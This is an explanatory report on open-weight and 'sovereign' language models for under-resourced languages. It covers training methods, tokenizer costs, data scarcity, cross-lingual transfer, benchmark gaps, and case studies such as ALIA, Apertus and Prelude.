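# Open-weight language models for under-resourced languages: cultural fit, local law and sovereignty

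## What these models are and why groups build them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, answers questions and translates. Companies in the United States and China have developed nearly all of the top-ranked ones, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects in other countries kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Since about 2023, governments, universities, companies and associations of speakers have been building their own models for languages and countries that they think those companies serve badly. Most of the government-backed projects let anyone download the resulting models. The builders complain that the dominant models use language clumsily, make foreign assumptions and disregard local law, and that a supplier abroad could cut off access. A home-built model could solve one of these problems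 without solving the others.

### How a model learns from text

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The program splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

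The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A p of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode the spelling, grammar, facts and phrases that recur in the text. Patterns that rarely occur have little effect on the weights, so the mix of languages in the text matters a great deal.

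The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, released ALIA, a model with 40.4 billion weights, in June 2026 and gives unusually full figures for it in its documentation, *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*. BSC trained the model from scratch, starting with random weights, on 9.37 trillion tokens of computer code and text in 35 European languages. It then used 424 billion tokens of high-quality text, and 39 billion more to lengthen the passages the model can process at once. Many other projects avoid the expense of training from scratch. They start with the finished weights of another group's model, called the base model, and train it further on text in their own language. This is called continued pretraining.

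A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, publishes such a model, called Prelude, which has 9 billion weights. In mid-2026 Prelude was still in training and had received no instruction tuning or safety training. The consortium offers it for research on how models learn and warns against using it in practice.

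Instruction tuning turns such a program into an assistant by continuing its training on example requests with good answers. For ALIA, BSC used about 714,000 conversations, of which 328,000 were in English and 87,000 in Catalan. In a last round, BSC used some 70,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one rated above the other, and adjusted the weights to favour the better answer. About a quarter of the pairs dealt with safety. BSC generated much of this material with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and also used it to rate the answers. These later stages need much less hardware than pretraining. BSC ran them on 32 and 48 graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic, whereas OpenEuroLLM is using 1,024 to pretrain a model less than a quarter of ALIA's size.

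### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

All this produces a file of weights. Prelude has 9.1 billion weights at two bytes each, so its file is about 18 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download and run the file, but may withhold everything else. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the code, the documentation, and the training data or the means to rebuild it.

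| What an outsider can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on a computer of their own | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train it further on new text | Only as far as the owner offers this | Yes, if the licence allows | Yes, if the licence allows |
| Find out which texts went into it | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Repeat the training with changes | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power |

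People use "open source" for both of the last two columns, which causes confusion. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, objects that Meta's Llama is called open source although Meta does not release its full data and code, and that this limits the assurance anyone can have in critical uses. Some locally built models are also only partly disclosed. BSC releases the weights of Salamandra, an earlier BSC model, under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, but the European Open Source AI Index, a database of what developers disclose, has found no training code for it.

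EuroLLM-22B, a model for European languages, goes further in openness. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* uses the strongest label, "fully open-source". The index's entry on *EuroLLM* partly supports that label, since the developers list their pretraining datasets by name and version and have published the conversations they used for tuning. Listing the datasets is still weaker than releasing them, because an outsider can rebuild the collection only while every dataset remains available.

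### A language's case and a state's case

An under-resourced language has little digital text, few datasets and few tools relative to its number of speakers. The Government of Catalonia, in *Barcelona Supercomputing Center and operators in the GSMA agree to develop AI tools in non-global languages*, says only seven of some 7,000 languages have a large digital infrastructure: English, Spanish, French, Mandarin, Arabic, German and Japanese. Catalan, with ten million speakers, is not among them, and neither is Indonesian, which has more than 200 million speakers according to Gordon (2026) in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (*Fortune*).

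Many "sovereign" projects serve languages that have no such shortage, so they need a different justification from projects for Basque. German and Japanese are on the Catalan government's list, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) names Germany and Japan among the countries training models from scratch and aiming to reach the frontier. Korean is not on the list, and Gordon calls it low-resource, but it has far more text than Basque or Odia, and a consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom has built a 519-billion-parameter model for it. Portugal's Amália, the subject of *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026), serves European Portuguese, although most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil.

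For Catalan, too, language support and a domestic supplier are separate issues. Ara's *European AI will not speak Catalan if it is not an official language* (2026) attributes the language's absence from the European Union's official translation tools to its lack of official status rather than to missing data. Softcatalà's *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local*, a guide from an association that makes Catalan software, recommends Alibaba's Qwen, with Google's Gemma as the alternative, to people who want a Catalan-capable model on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. That may be enough for someone who wants to draft a letter in Catalan, but it doesn't help a government that wants its own supplier.

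The word "sovereign" belongs to the state's case, and nobody has settled what it means. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, went through papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews and found no universally accepted definition. Their working definition has three parts:

- Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in close step with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
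- The training data come from the country, or the developers have selected them, so as to reflect its languages, culture and values.
- The makers present the model, explicitly or implicitly, as a national alternative to the globally dominant and mainly English-centred ones.

These conditions do not require open weights or training from scratch. Chae and colleagues include Thai and Nordic models built on Llama 3. They also include Alibaba's Qwen as a sovereign model in China, although it is used as a foreign base model in Thailand. The last condition concerns presentation, so whether a model counts as sovereign depends partly on whether someone describes it that way.

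The CNAS index uses a different definition. It covers government-backed initiatives that are explicitly tied to national strategic interests and involve material public investment in domestic computing, models or data, so a company working without public money can meet the academic definition but not this one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that followed a June 2026 workshop, describes the term as politically potent but analytically ambiguous. It suggests reading it as "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that match its interests.

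### Who builds them, and how many there are

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. Its central government mostly selects and funds developers rather than training models itself. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which it launched in March 2024, it picked 12 organisations to develop models and gives them subsidised computing. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes two models that the mission released on 4 November 2026. EKA-1, from the company Soket Labs, covers English and the 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution. Dhīr, from ZenteiQ, comes in two small versions that can run offline on a phone. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* lists the mission's earlier releases, which include Param2, from a consortium around the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and two models from the company Sarvam AI.

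Regional governments also back such projects. The Government of Catalonia funds Aina, a project at BSC that produces Catalan text collections and models and gives them to anyone who wants to build on them. Its goal, as stated in BSC's launch announcement, *AINA is born*, was to avoid the "digital extinction" of the language. BSC's ALIA, which Chavez lists as a Spanish project, continues that work at a larger scale. BSC concentrated ALIA's tuning on five languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Catalan government now wants to export the approach, and BSC has signed an agreement with the telephone operators VEON and Beeline Kazakhstan to extend it to languages such as Kazakh. Regions including Bavaria, Tamil Nadu and Sarawak launched six new projects in the first half of 2026, as many as in the previous three years combined.

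Countries also pool their efforts. OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, according to its *First year progress and next steps* (2026). Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, which belongs to an American chipmaker, co-leads it. Prelude covers 36 languages, but about 80 per cent of its planned 10 trillion training tokens are English, code and mathematics. In Latin America, 60 institutions in 15 countries are developing Latam-GPT.

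A smaller group built EuroLLM-22B, with universities doing the core work, including Edinburgh, CentraleSupélec near Paris and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. The model appeared in December 2025 and covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 more. Universities often work with both a government and a company. For example, the University of the Basque Country and the company EJIE built Latxa, an open-weight Basque model, with the Basque Government's support. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* (2026) records a grant of supercomputer time to Latxa's makers. The project summary rates Latxa close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two American models from 2024.

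Companies differ widely in how much they spend on a model and whether they build it themselves. SK Telecom pretrained A.X K1, its Korean model with 519 billion parameters, for about 73 days on up to 1,536 processors. Votee AI in Hong Kong makes a far cheaper model for Cantonese. In September 2026 Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic model that the Chinese company MiniMax had developed for it. Language communities seldom have the means to pretrain a model, so they contribute in other ways. Diari de la Llengua reports in *Intel·ligència artificial en català amb caliu humà* (2026) that Softcatalà opened two platforms in November 2026 where speakers help to improve the spoken and written Catalan of AI models.

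CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Computing infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, accounts for 59 per cent of the projects and datasets for 9 per cent. The other 32 per cent build or adapt models. That is about 60 projects (CNAS gives approximately 63), of which 21 train models from scratch.

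How many release their weights is known only for an earlier state of the index, with data to January 2026. Chavez, one of its three compilers, went through the 50 model projects it then held:

| Release of weights | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Released under a permissive licence | 26 |
| Released with restrictions, such as no commercial use | 11 |
| Announced as open, not yet released | 6 |
| Closed | 3 |
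| Unclear | 4 |

Chavez counts 86 per cent of the projects as open, including the six that had only promised to be. People could download weights from 37 projects, or 74 per cent. The index is an imperfect measure of work on under-resourced languages because it omits what companies and volunteers do without government backing and includes projects outside that field, such as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer.

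### What the builders claim

Some motives have little to do with language. In the Middle East and much of Asia, as Gordon observes, the aim is to build a domestic industry that benefits the economy. A government with that aim could count a project a success even if its citizens kept using ChatGPT. Builders make four main claims for the models themselves.

The oldest reason groups build these models is language quality. "The whole AI revolution is in English and Mandarin," Votee AI's founder, Pak-Sun Ting, told Gordon. He said Cantonese is the language of schools, hospitals and police communications in Hong Kong, and that AI that leaves these out is "essentially useless". The Indian government's PIB, in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), also says models need training on Indian languages and local data to be relevant and effective.

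Cultural fit is a further claim beyond fluency. Accent Obert (2026), a body that promotes Catalan online, warns that a model may "speak Catalan" and still rely on foreign cultural assumptions. In Bangkok in February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries declared that countries must own the development of models if these are to reflect their "languages, cultures, and values". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, so Huang has an interest in governments believing this. Chae and colleagues say the popular belief that such models serve their target users well is untested.

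Builders' promises of legal compliance have at least two meanings. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes models that are "compliant" under EU regulations, which concerns how a developer gathers data and documents the work. PIB speaks of AI systems "rooted in local languages, datasets, and regulatory frameworks", which could also cover the answers a model gives, or refuses to give, about people's rights. A developer can respect copyright and still release a model that gives wrong answers about the local penal code.

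Some groups want their own models so that no one else can cut off their access. Ting does not want to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off". The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM* lists "limited openness and uncertain availability" among the risks of relying on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that models such as EKA-1 and Dhīr strengthen the country's strategic autonomy. According to Stanford FSI, after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, the reaction abroad focused more on Washington's control over a "kill switch" than on the model's dangers.

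## Why general models do worse in small languages

General models do worse in small languages for two technical reasons. Developers have little text in these languages to train on, and tokenizers split the words into more pieces than English words. The two problems tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one hurts performance. Transfer helps with both, because a model can use in one language much of what it learned in another. On some tests, transfer has brought the best models of 2026 close to their English level in Swahili and Yoruba, but models still get most exam questions wrong in languages such as Ewe, in Ghana, and Jju, in Nigeria.

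### Too little text, and much of it unsuitable

Developers take much of their training text from the web. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The snapshots dated from 2013 to April 2024, and about 40 per cent of the documents in them were in English. The researchers sorted the rest by language and cleaned it, which left 20 terabytes of text.

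| Language | Text in FineWeb2 (gigabytes) | Share of the 20 terabytes | Words (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 5,820 | 29% | 589 |
| Indonesian | 349 | 1.7% | 60 |
| Hindi | 121 | 0.6% | 11.2 |
| Catalan | 40 | 0.2% | 8.3 |
| Basque | 4.3 | 0.02% | 0.71 |
| Swahili | 3.1 | 0.015% | 0.57 |
| Amharic | 2.5 | 0.012% | 0.24 |

The number of speakers does not predict these figures well. Hindi has many times more speakers than Catalan but only a third more words of text. Swahili has about a thousandth as many words as Russian. Even at four tokens a word, all the Swahili text would equal well under 0.1% of the tokens BSC used to train ALIA. A model therefore has few examples from which to learn the rarer words and constructions.

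Most languages have far less web text than Swahili. The FineWeb2 dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70 per cent of all the combinations, more than half the documents come from websites with Bible or Wikipedia content. A model trained on little else in a language has few examples of how people write to a landlord or describe pain to a doctor.

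Some of the text collected for small languages is in another language. A program labels each page by language, and it often labels pages in a large language as a smaller, related one. Penedo and colleagues warn that such errors can account for more than 90 per cent of the pages in a small language's collection. Their Swahili test models did best after the team removed almost 65 per cent of the pages labelled as Swahili. The team also filtered the worst-affected collections with lists of words typical of each language, but FineWeb2 still has 3.4 gigabytes of text labelled as Middle High German, which went out of use around 1500. That is more than it has for Swahili, and most of it is probably in another language.

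When pages in a larger neighbouring language are mislabelled as the smaller one, a model trained on them picks up the larger language's words and spelling. From machine-translated pages, the model also learns translation errors and English turns of phrase as if they belonged to the smaller language.

### More tokens for the same text

Most tokenizers are built with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in sample text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full (131,072 tokens for Mistral's tokenizer, Tekken). English dominates the samples, so common English words become single tokens, while words from small languages stay split into several tokens.

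Fertility is the usual measure of this:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Suppose, for illustration, that a tokenizer uses an average of 4 tokens per word in one language and 1.3 in English. A 1,000-word text then takes 4,000 tokens instead of 1,300. Companies charge by the token, so processing the text costs about three times as much as in English. A model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. A window of 8,000 tokens holds 2,000 words of that language but about 6,150 words of English.

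The example assumes that both versions have the same number of words, which real translations rarely do. Basque, for instance, puts "in the house" into one word, *etxean*. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so fertility is undefined for them unless someone first decides where the words end. A safer measure is the number of tokens in a translation divided by the number in the English original. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, calculated this ratio for professional translations of 123 news documents:

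| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral (Tekken) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Catalan | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The token penalty relative to English is moderate for languages in the Latin alphabet, but for other scripts it depends heavily on the tokenizer. A 128,000-token window holds only as much Khmer text as would fit in about 53,000 tokens of English with Gemma's tokenizer, or about 9,000 with Mistral's. In long conversations, the extra cost can grow faster than the token ratio because many programs resend the whole history at each turn and some suppliers charge more for long inputs. In Serval's simulation with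 Google's prices, a French conversation reached the higher price at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41.

A model can do worse in a language because of how its tokenizer splits words, and more text does not fix this. Before byte-pair encoding starts, a fixed rule splits the text into chunks, and no token can cross a chunk boundary. Some rules count only letters as parts of a word. In Hindi and many other South and Southeast Asian languages, a vowel after a consonant is written as a sign attached to it, and computers do not class these signs as letters. These rules therefore break words apart at the vowels. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) points out that developers easily mistake the result for a shortage of data and then spend money on text that cannot help.

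A tokenizer designed for parity should use roughly the same number of tokens for the same content in each language. The simplest method is to change the mix of languages in its training text. Serval trained tokenizers on a fixed amount of text from the European Parliament and varied only the share of French. With no French in the training text, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English, and with a quarter French it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25 to 75 per cent cut the French token count by only another 2.3 per cent and increased the English count by 3.8 per cent. Parity-aware byte-pair encoding, which Serval also describes, chooses pairs to favour the languages it has so far compressed worst. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) presents a shared vocabulary for 13 languages that comes within 0.05 tokens per word of single-language tokenizers.

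A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, so every token added for one language takes a place from another. Serval's French tokenizer needs 11.5 per cent fewer tokens than Mistral's in French, but 30 to 38 per cent more in Spanish and German. A developer who replaces the tokenizer of a finished model must also train the model further so that it learns what the new tokens stand for.

Fragmented words may also make the answers worse, but this is less certain. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility (tokens per word) with accuracy for ten models, now outdated, in 16 African languages. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Scarce text could produce the same pattern, since languages with little text also tend to have high fertility. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026)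 tried to separate the effects of tokenization and scarce text by measuring how closely a model's internal "assistant" pattern in 30 languages resembles the English one. A language's share of the web still predicted the resemblance after allowing for the tokenizer. Wolof needs only slightly more tokens than French, so the tokenizer can hardly be the main reason models handle Wolof so much worse.

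### What carries over from other languages

A model uses the same weights for every language. If it has learned from English text how water boils, it needs only enough Swahili to connect the Swahili words to that knowledge. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that the open-weight models it examined nearly always reasoned in English, even when they answered in another language.

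This can work remarkably well. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for Claude Fable 5.2 on Global-MMLU, a translated American exam. In Swahili the model reaches 99.2 per cent of its English score, although the public web offers so little Swahili. (Anthropic may have trained it on more than FineWeb2 contains.)

Transfer cannot supply facts that nobody has written down in a large language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from school, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. It separates facts about a place that English reference works cover from facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or details about minor historical figures. Four frontier models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the second group. GPT-5.5 did the sorting and agreed with human annotators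 on about 80 per cent of a sample of 100 questions.

Taken together, 23 models did no better than guessing on 13.6 per cent of the questions about particular places, whether the questions were in the original language or in English. The share was 34 per cent for Ghana and 30 per cent for Nigeria. Many of the 23 models are small, so the strongest models may answer some of these questions correctly. But the failures are concentrated in a few countries, as one would expect if the training data lacked text about them.

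Models do not reliably recall in one language the facts they learned in another. A model may have learned a fact from Indonesian text, for example, but be unable to recall it when asked in English. On questions tied to a place, all four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and people did not check all the translations, so errors in them could account for part of this difference.

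Training on one language can also make a model worse at another. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps or harms another, for every pair among 38 languages. It also models the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages can make a model worse at each of them because its capacity is limited. These experiments used models of at most 2 billion weights. The problem should matter less for frontier models, but it is serious for anyone who wants a small model to cover many languages.

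### How large the gap is in 2026

On translated exams, the best models now score almost as well in other languages as in English, at least in the languages that developers report. Among the 14 languages in Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 does worst in Yoruba, where it reaches 98.5 per cent of its English score. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model in the table, reaches 87.0 per cent in Yoruba and 94.0 per cent in Swahili. In an earlier version of the table, based on a different translated exam, the best Claude model reached 80.3 per cent in Yoruba and the weakest 52.7 per cent.

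Results on native exams are more mixed. The best average across the 91 languages of INCLUDE-2.0 was 79.7 per cent, by Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the best open-weight model, Gemma 4-31B, averaged 67.3 per cent. Understanding the question is no longer the main obstacle for frontier models. Romanou and colleagues compared each model's answers to place-related questions in each language with its answers to the same questions in English. Frontier models did significantly better in English in only 2 of 355 comparisons, but the 20 open-weight models did so in 674 of 1,800, and their gap did not reliably narrow as models grew larger. This gap matters for local projects because they can download only open-weight models.

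The table shows the best score by any model in some of the languages. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

| Language | Questions | Best score | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish | 2,765 | 94.8% | GPT-5.5 |
| Gujarati | 321 | 92.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Nepali | 1,316 | 90.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Indonesian | 11,045 | 87.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Telugu | 11,237 | 83.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
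| Dagbani (Ghana) | 1,160 | 56.0% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Maithili (India) | 245 | 47.1% | Gemma 3-12B |
| Ga (Ghana) | 1,837 | 46.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Ewe (Ghana) | 350 | 45.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Jju (Nigeria) | 599 | 34.4% | Mistral 7B |
| Oromo (Ethiopia) | 993 | 27.0% | Gemma 3-4B |

The exams differ in subject and difficulty, so these scores do not rank the languages. The Telugu exams may be harder than the Nepali ones, for example. Scores near 25 per cent do mean that the models did little better than guessing, and where a small model like Mistral 7B comes first, the order is probably due to chance. Some of the questions may be faulty. The best score in Galician was 31.7 per cent, which seems too low because Galician is closely related to Portuguese and has more text in FineWeb2 than Basque. The Oromo result also looks too low beside *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test on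 African culture and news, in which GPT-5.2 scored 80.2 in Oromo when given the relevant evidence. Its average over ten African languages was 81.9, against 97.5 in English.

Multiple-choice exams require a model to read a language but not to write it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0, on AfroBench-Lite, a set of tests in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English, but models were notably worse at translating into African languages, which requires writing them.

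Skorobogat and colleagues tested writing by having models translate an English text through four languages in turn and back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared the result with the original and deducted points for errors. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 97.0 per cent of texts when all four languages had plenty of data, and on 95.5 per cent for a chain of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. It passed on 78.5 per cent for Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and on 40.0 per cent for Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemma 4-31B, the next best model on these last two chains, passed on 60.0 per cent of texts for the first and 4.0 per cent for the second.

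One bad translation can spoil a whole chain, so a single translation into Guarani will succeed more often than these figures suggest. The comparisons between chains, and between Gemini and the open-weight models, are still informative.

Nobody knows how much worse general models do in most of the world's languages. *Nsanku* (2026) tests translation in 43 languages of Ghana, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that only about 20 per cent of the test sets for the least-resourced languages contain text originally written in the language, and most of the others are translations. A translated test can show whether a model understands Ewe, but it rarely covers anything that only Ewe speakers have written down.

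## How such a model is built: from scratch or from a foreign base

For a model with 70 billion weights, continued pretraining may need only a fiftieth of the computing that training from scratch takes. Training from scratch lets builders choose the texts, the share of each language and how words are split into tokens, but few make all of these choices independently. ALIA, Prelude and the Swiss model Apertus all began with random weights, but their builders still reused something from foreign models.

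### Collecting text and choosing a tokenizer

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of fully open models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, in September 2025. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training both models on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text is in languages other than English.

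The team took most of the non-English text from FineWeb2, removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, and masked email addresses and bank account numbers. In nine languages, it also dropped the 5 per cent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. For the 20 languages with the most text, the team used another classifier to find structured, informative documents and at first kept only the best third.

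The other 1,790 or so languages have too little text for that kind of selection. For these, the team used a random third of the text, and later a random tenth, so that each language kept its relative size on the web. For Swahili, a third of FineWeb2 is about 190 million words. The team discarded as large a share of the Swahili text as of the Russian, but the random cut didn't improve its quality, and pages in the wrong language stayed in. A builder who cared mainly about Swahili would keep all the text and work on cleaning it.

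Apertus uses Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer, Tekken. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose it after comparing it with those of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on text in 55 languages. Its token counts were the most even across languages, and its vocabulary is half the size of Gemma's. But in Serval's test, Tekken needed 14 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English, the kind of disparity that a summary figure for 55 languages can hide.

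OpenEuroLLM trained its own tokenizer for Prelude, with about 262,000 tokens chosen for European languages. A large vocabulary uses a large share of a small model's weights. Prelude stores 4,096 numbers for each token at the input and another 4,096 at the output, for a total of 2.1 billion of its 9.1 billion weights. Halving the vocabulary would free a billion weights for other uses, but more words would be split into several tokens.

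### How much English to include

Builders rarely give every language the same share. If a language makes up a share p of the collected text, a builder can draw from it in proportion to

p^(1/τ)

where τ, the "temperature", is a number the builder chooses. With τ = 1, each language keeps its natural share. A higher τ favours the small ones. FineWeb2 has about 1,900 times as much Russian as Swahili, and τ = 3.3 would cut that ratio to about 10. The training program would then have to repeat the Swahili text many times, along with any rubbish in it.

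Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues tested both settings in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), using models with 3 billion weights trained on 25 to 400 languages. They measured loss, the average −log p penalty on text the model had not seen. With natural shares, adding languages hardly changed the loss on those already included, but with τ = 3.3 it raised the loss by up to 0.1. They attributed the increase to noisy text from the smallest languages. Apertus, which some of the same researchers worked on, keeps the natural shares.

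Developers can also change each language's share of the data during training. *TildeOpen 30b* describes a model with 30 billion weights for Nordic and Eastern European languages, funded by the European Commission. Its builders sampled the languages evenly at the start and end of training and let the larger ones dominate in between. Foroutan and colleagues doubt that order matters much, because when they introduced languages in four different orders, the loss on most languages ended up about the same each time.

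Prelude's training data contains far more English than Apertus's. OpenEuroLLM's announcement of the finished base model, *Prelude 9B*, confirms the planned mix of 80 per cent English, mathematics and code. The project page labels the whole 80 per cent "English", although it also mentions code and mathematics. The announcement gives 35 languages and the project page gives 36. The model's documentation counts English as one of the 36, which may explain the difference.

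That seems an odd mix for a project meant to serve Europe's languages, but there are reasons for it. The first is that the amount of text in a language may matter more than its share. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 30 languages and varied the proportion of English in two ways:

- They held the total at 100 billion tokens, so that more English meant less of everything else. The other languages held up until English reached about 40 per cent, and then their loss rose.
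- They held the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top. The other languages did not suffer even when English made up 60 per cent.

Prelude's 20 per cent comes to about 2 trillion tokens, many times more than in either experiment. The builders may have had little more Maltese or Irish text to add, but they surely had more German and Polish text, since Apertus used around three times as much non-English text in total. For those two languages, the English share was a choice, and 80 per cent is higher than the second experiment supports.

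The other reason is transfer. OpenEuroLLM (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of mostly English text. The model beat EuroLLM-1.7B on translated versions of an American exam, in languages that EuroLLM was designed to cover, and used about a quarter of the computing. The exam tests knowledge and problem solving, so the result is a good argument for using high-quality English text to build a model that can reason. But the questions are multiple-choice, so they don't test whether the model can write decent Latvian.

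A large related language can help too. Foroutan and colleagues found that, for a group of Slavic languages, English and Russian were about equally useful as the main training language when it made up no more than half of the mix. Above half, Russian was slightly better if the smaller languages had little text. Using English and Russian together gave the lowest loss.

All these experiments used small models, and the averages for "other languages" can hide what happens to the smallest languages. OpenEuroLLM supplemented these experiments by training a range of models with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens each to look for the best share of the training data for each language.

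### The main training run

Builders usually save their best text for the end of training, when the weights change less and less. Apertus 70B's training had five stages. The shares below are calculated from the dataset sizes that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list, assuming that training drew from each dataset in proportion to its size.

| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Main change | Non-English web text | Code and mathematics |
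| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–5 | Broad web text | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 5–9 | Better English text | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 9–12 | More mathematics | 38% | 6% |
| 4 | 12–13.5 | Stricter selection in English and 20 other languages | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 13.5–15 | Wikipedia, translations and example tasks added | 33% | 11% |

As quality improved, the share of text in other languages shrank, because the best filtered text is English. After the fifth stage, the team trained on another 225 billion tokens with increasingly long documents, which extended the context window from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens.

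The Apertus team also changed how it calculated the training loss, leaving out about 2 per cent of the tokens. The model does not learn to predict the skipped tokens in a given passage, so if it starts to recite a text word for word, it tends to depart from the original.

A run of this size can go wrong in ways that small trials do not reveal. The team had tested its design on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, where it needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same loss. Late in the main run, the team tried less precise arithmetic, which was 26 per cent faster. After some 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and the team had to go back to an earlier copy of the weights. The 70B model also improved less in the last stage than the 8B model did. The researchers suspect they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, too low.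 They had no time to test this, and few public projects could afford to repeat such a run.

### Turning it into an assistant

The Apertus team collected about 4.2 million instruction-tuning examples in 149 languages, making some of the material itself. It assembled about 46,000 examples for Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. These include dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the varieties apart. The team had about 7,300 examples for African languages.

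Local examples are expensive, so builders want to know how well English ones can replace them. In tuning experiments reported in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), training on English mathematics examples raised accuracy in Tamil from 55.7 to 84.3 per cent, with no Tamil examples of the task. But training on English examples of retrieval (finding the right text for a query) lowered Tamil retrieval from 93.7 to 67.0 per cent, while English stayed within three points. The builder therefore has to check every task in every language.

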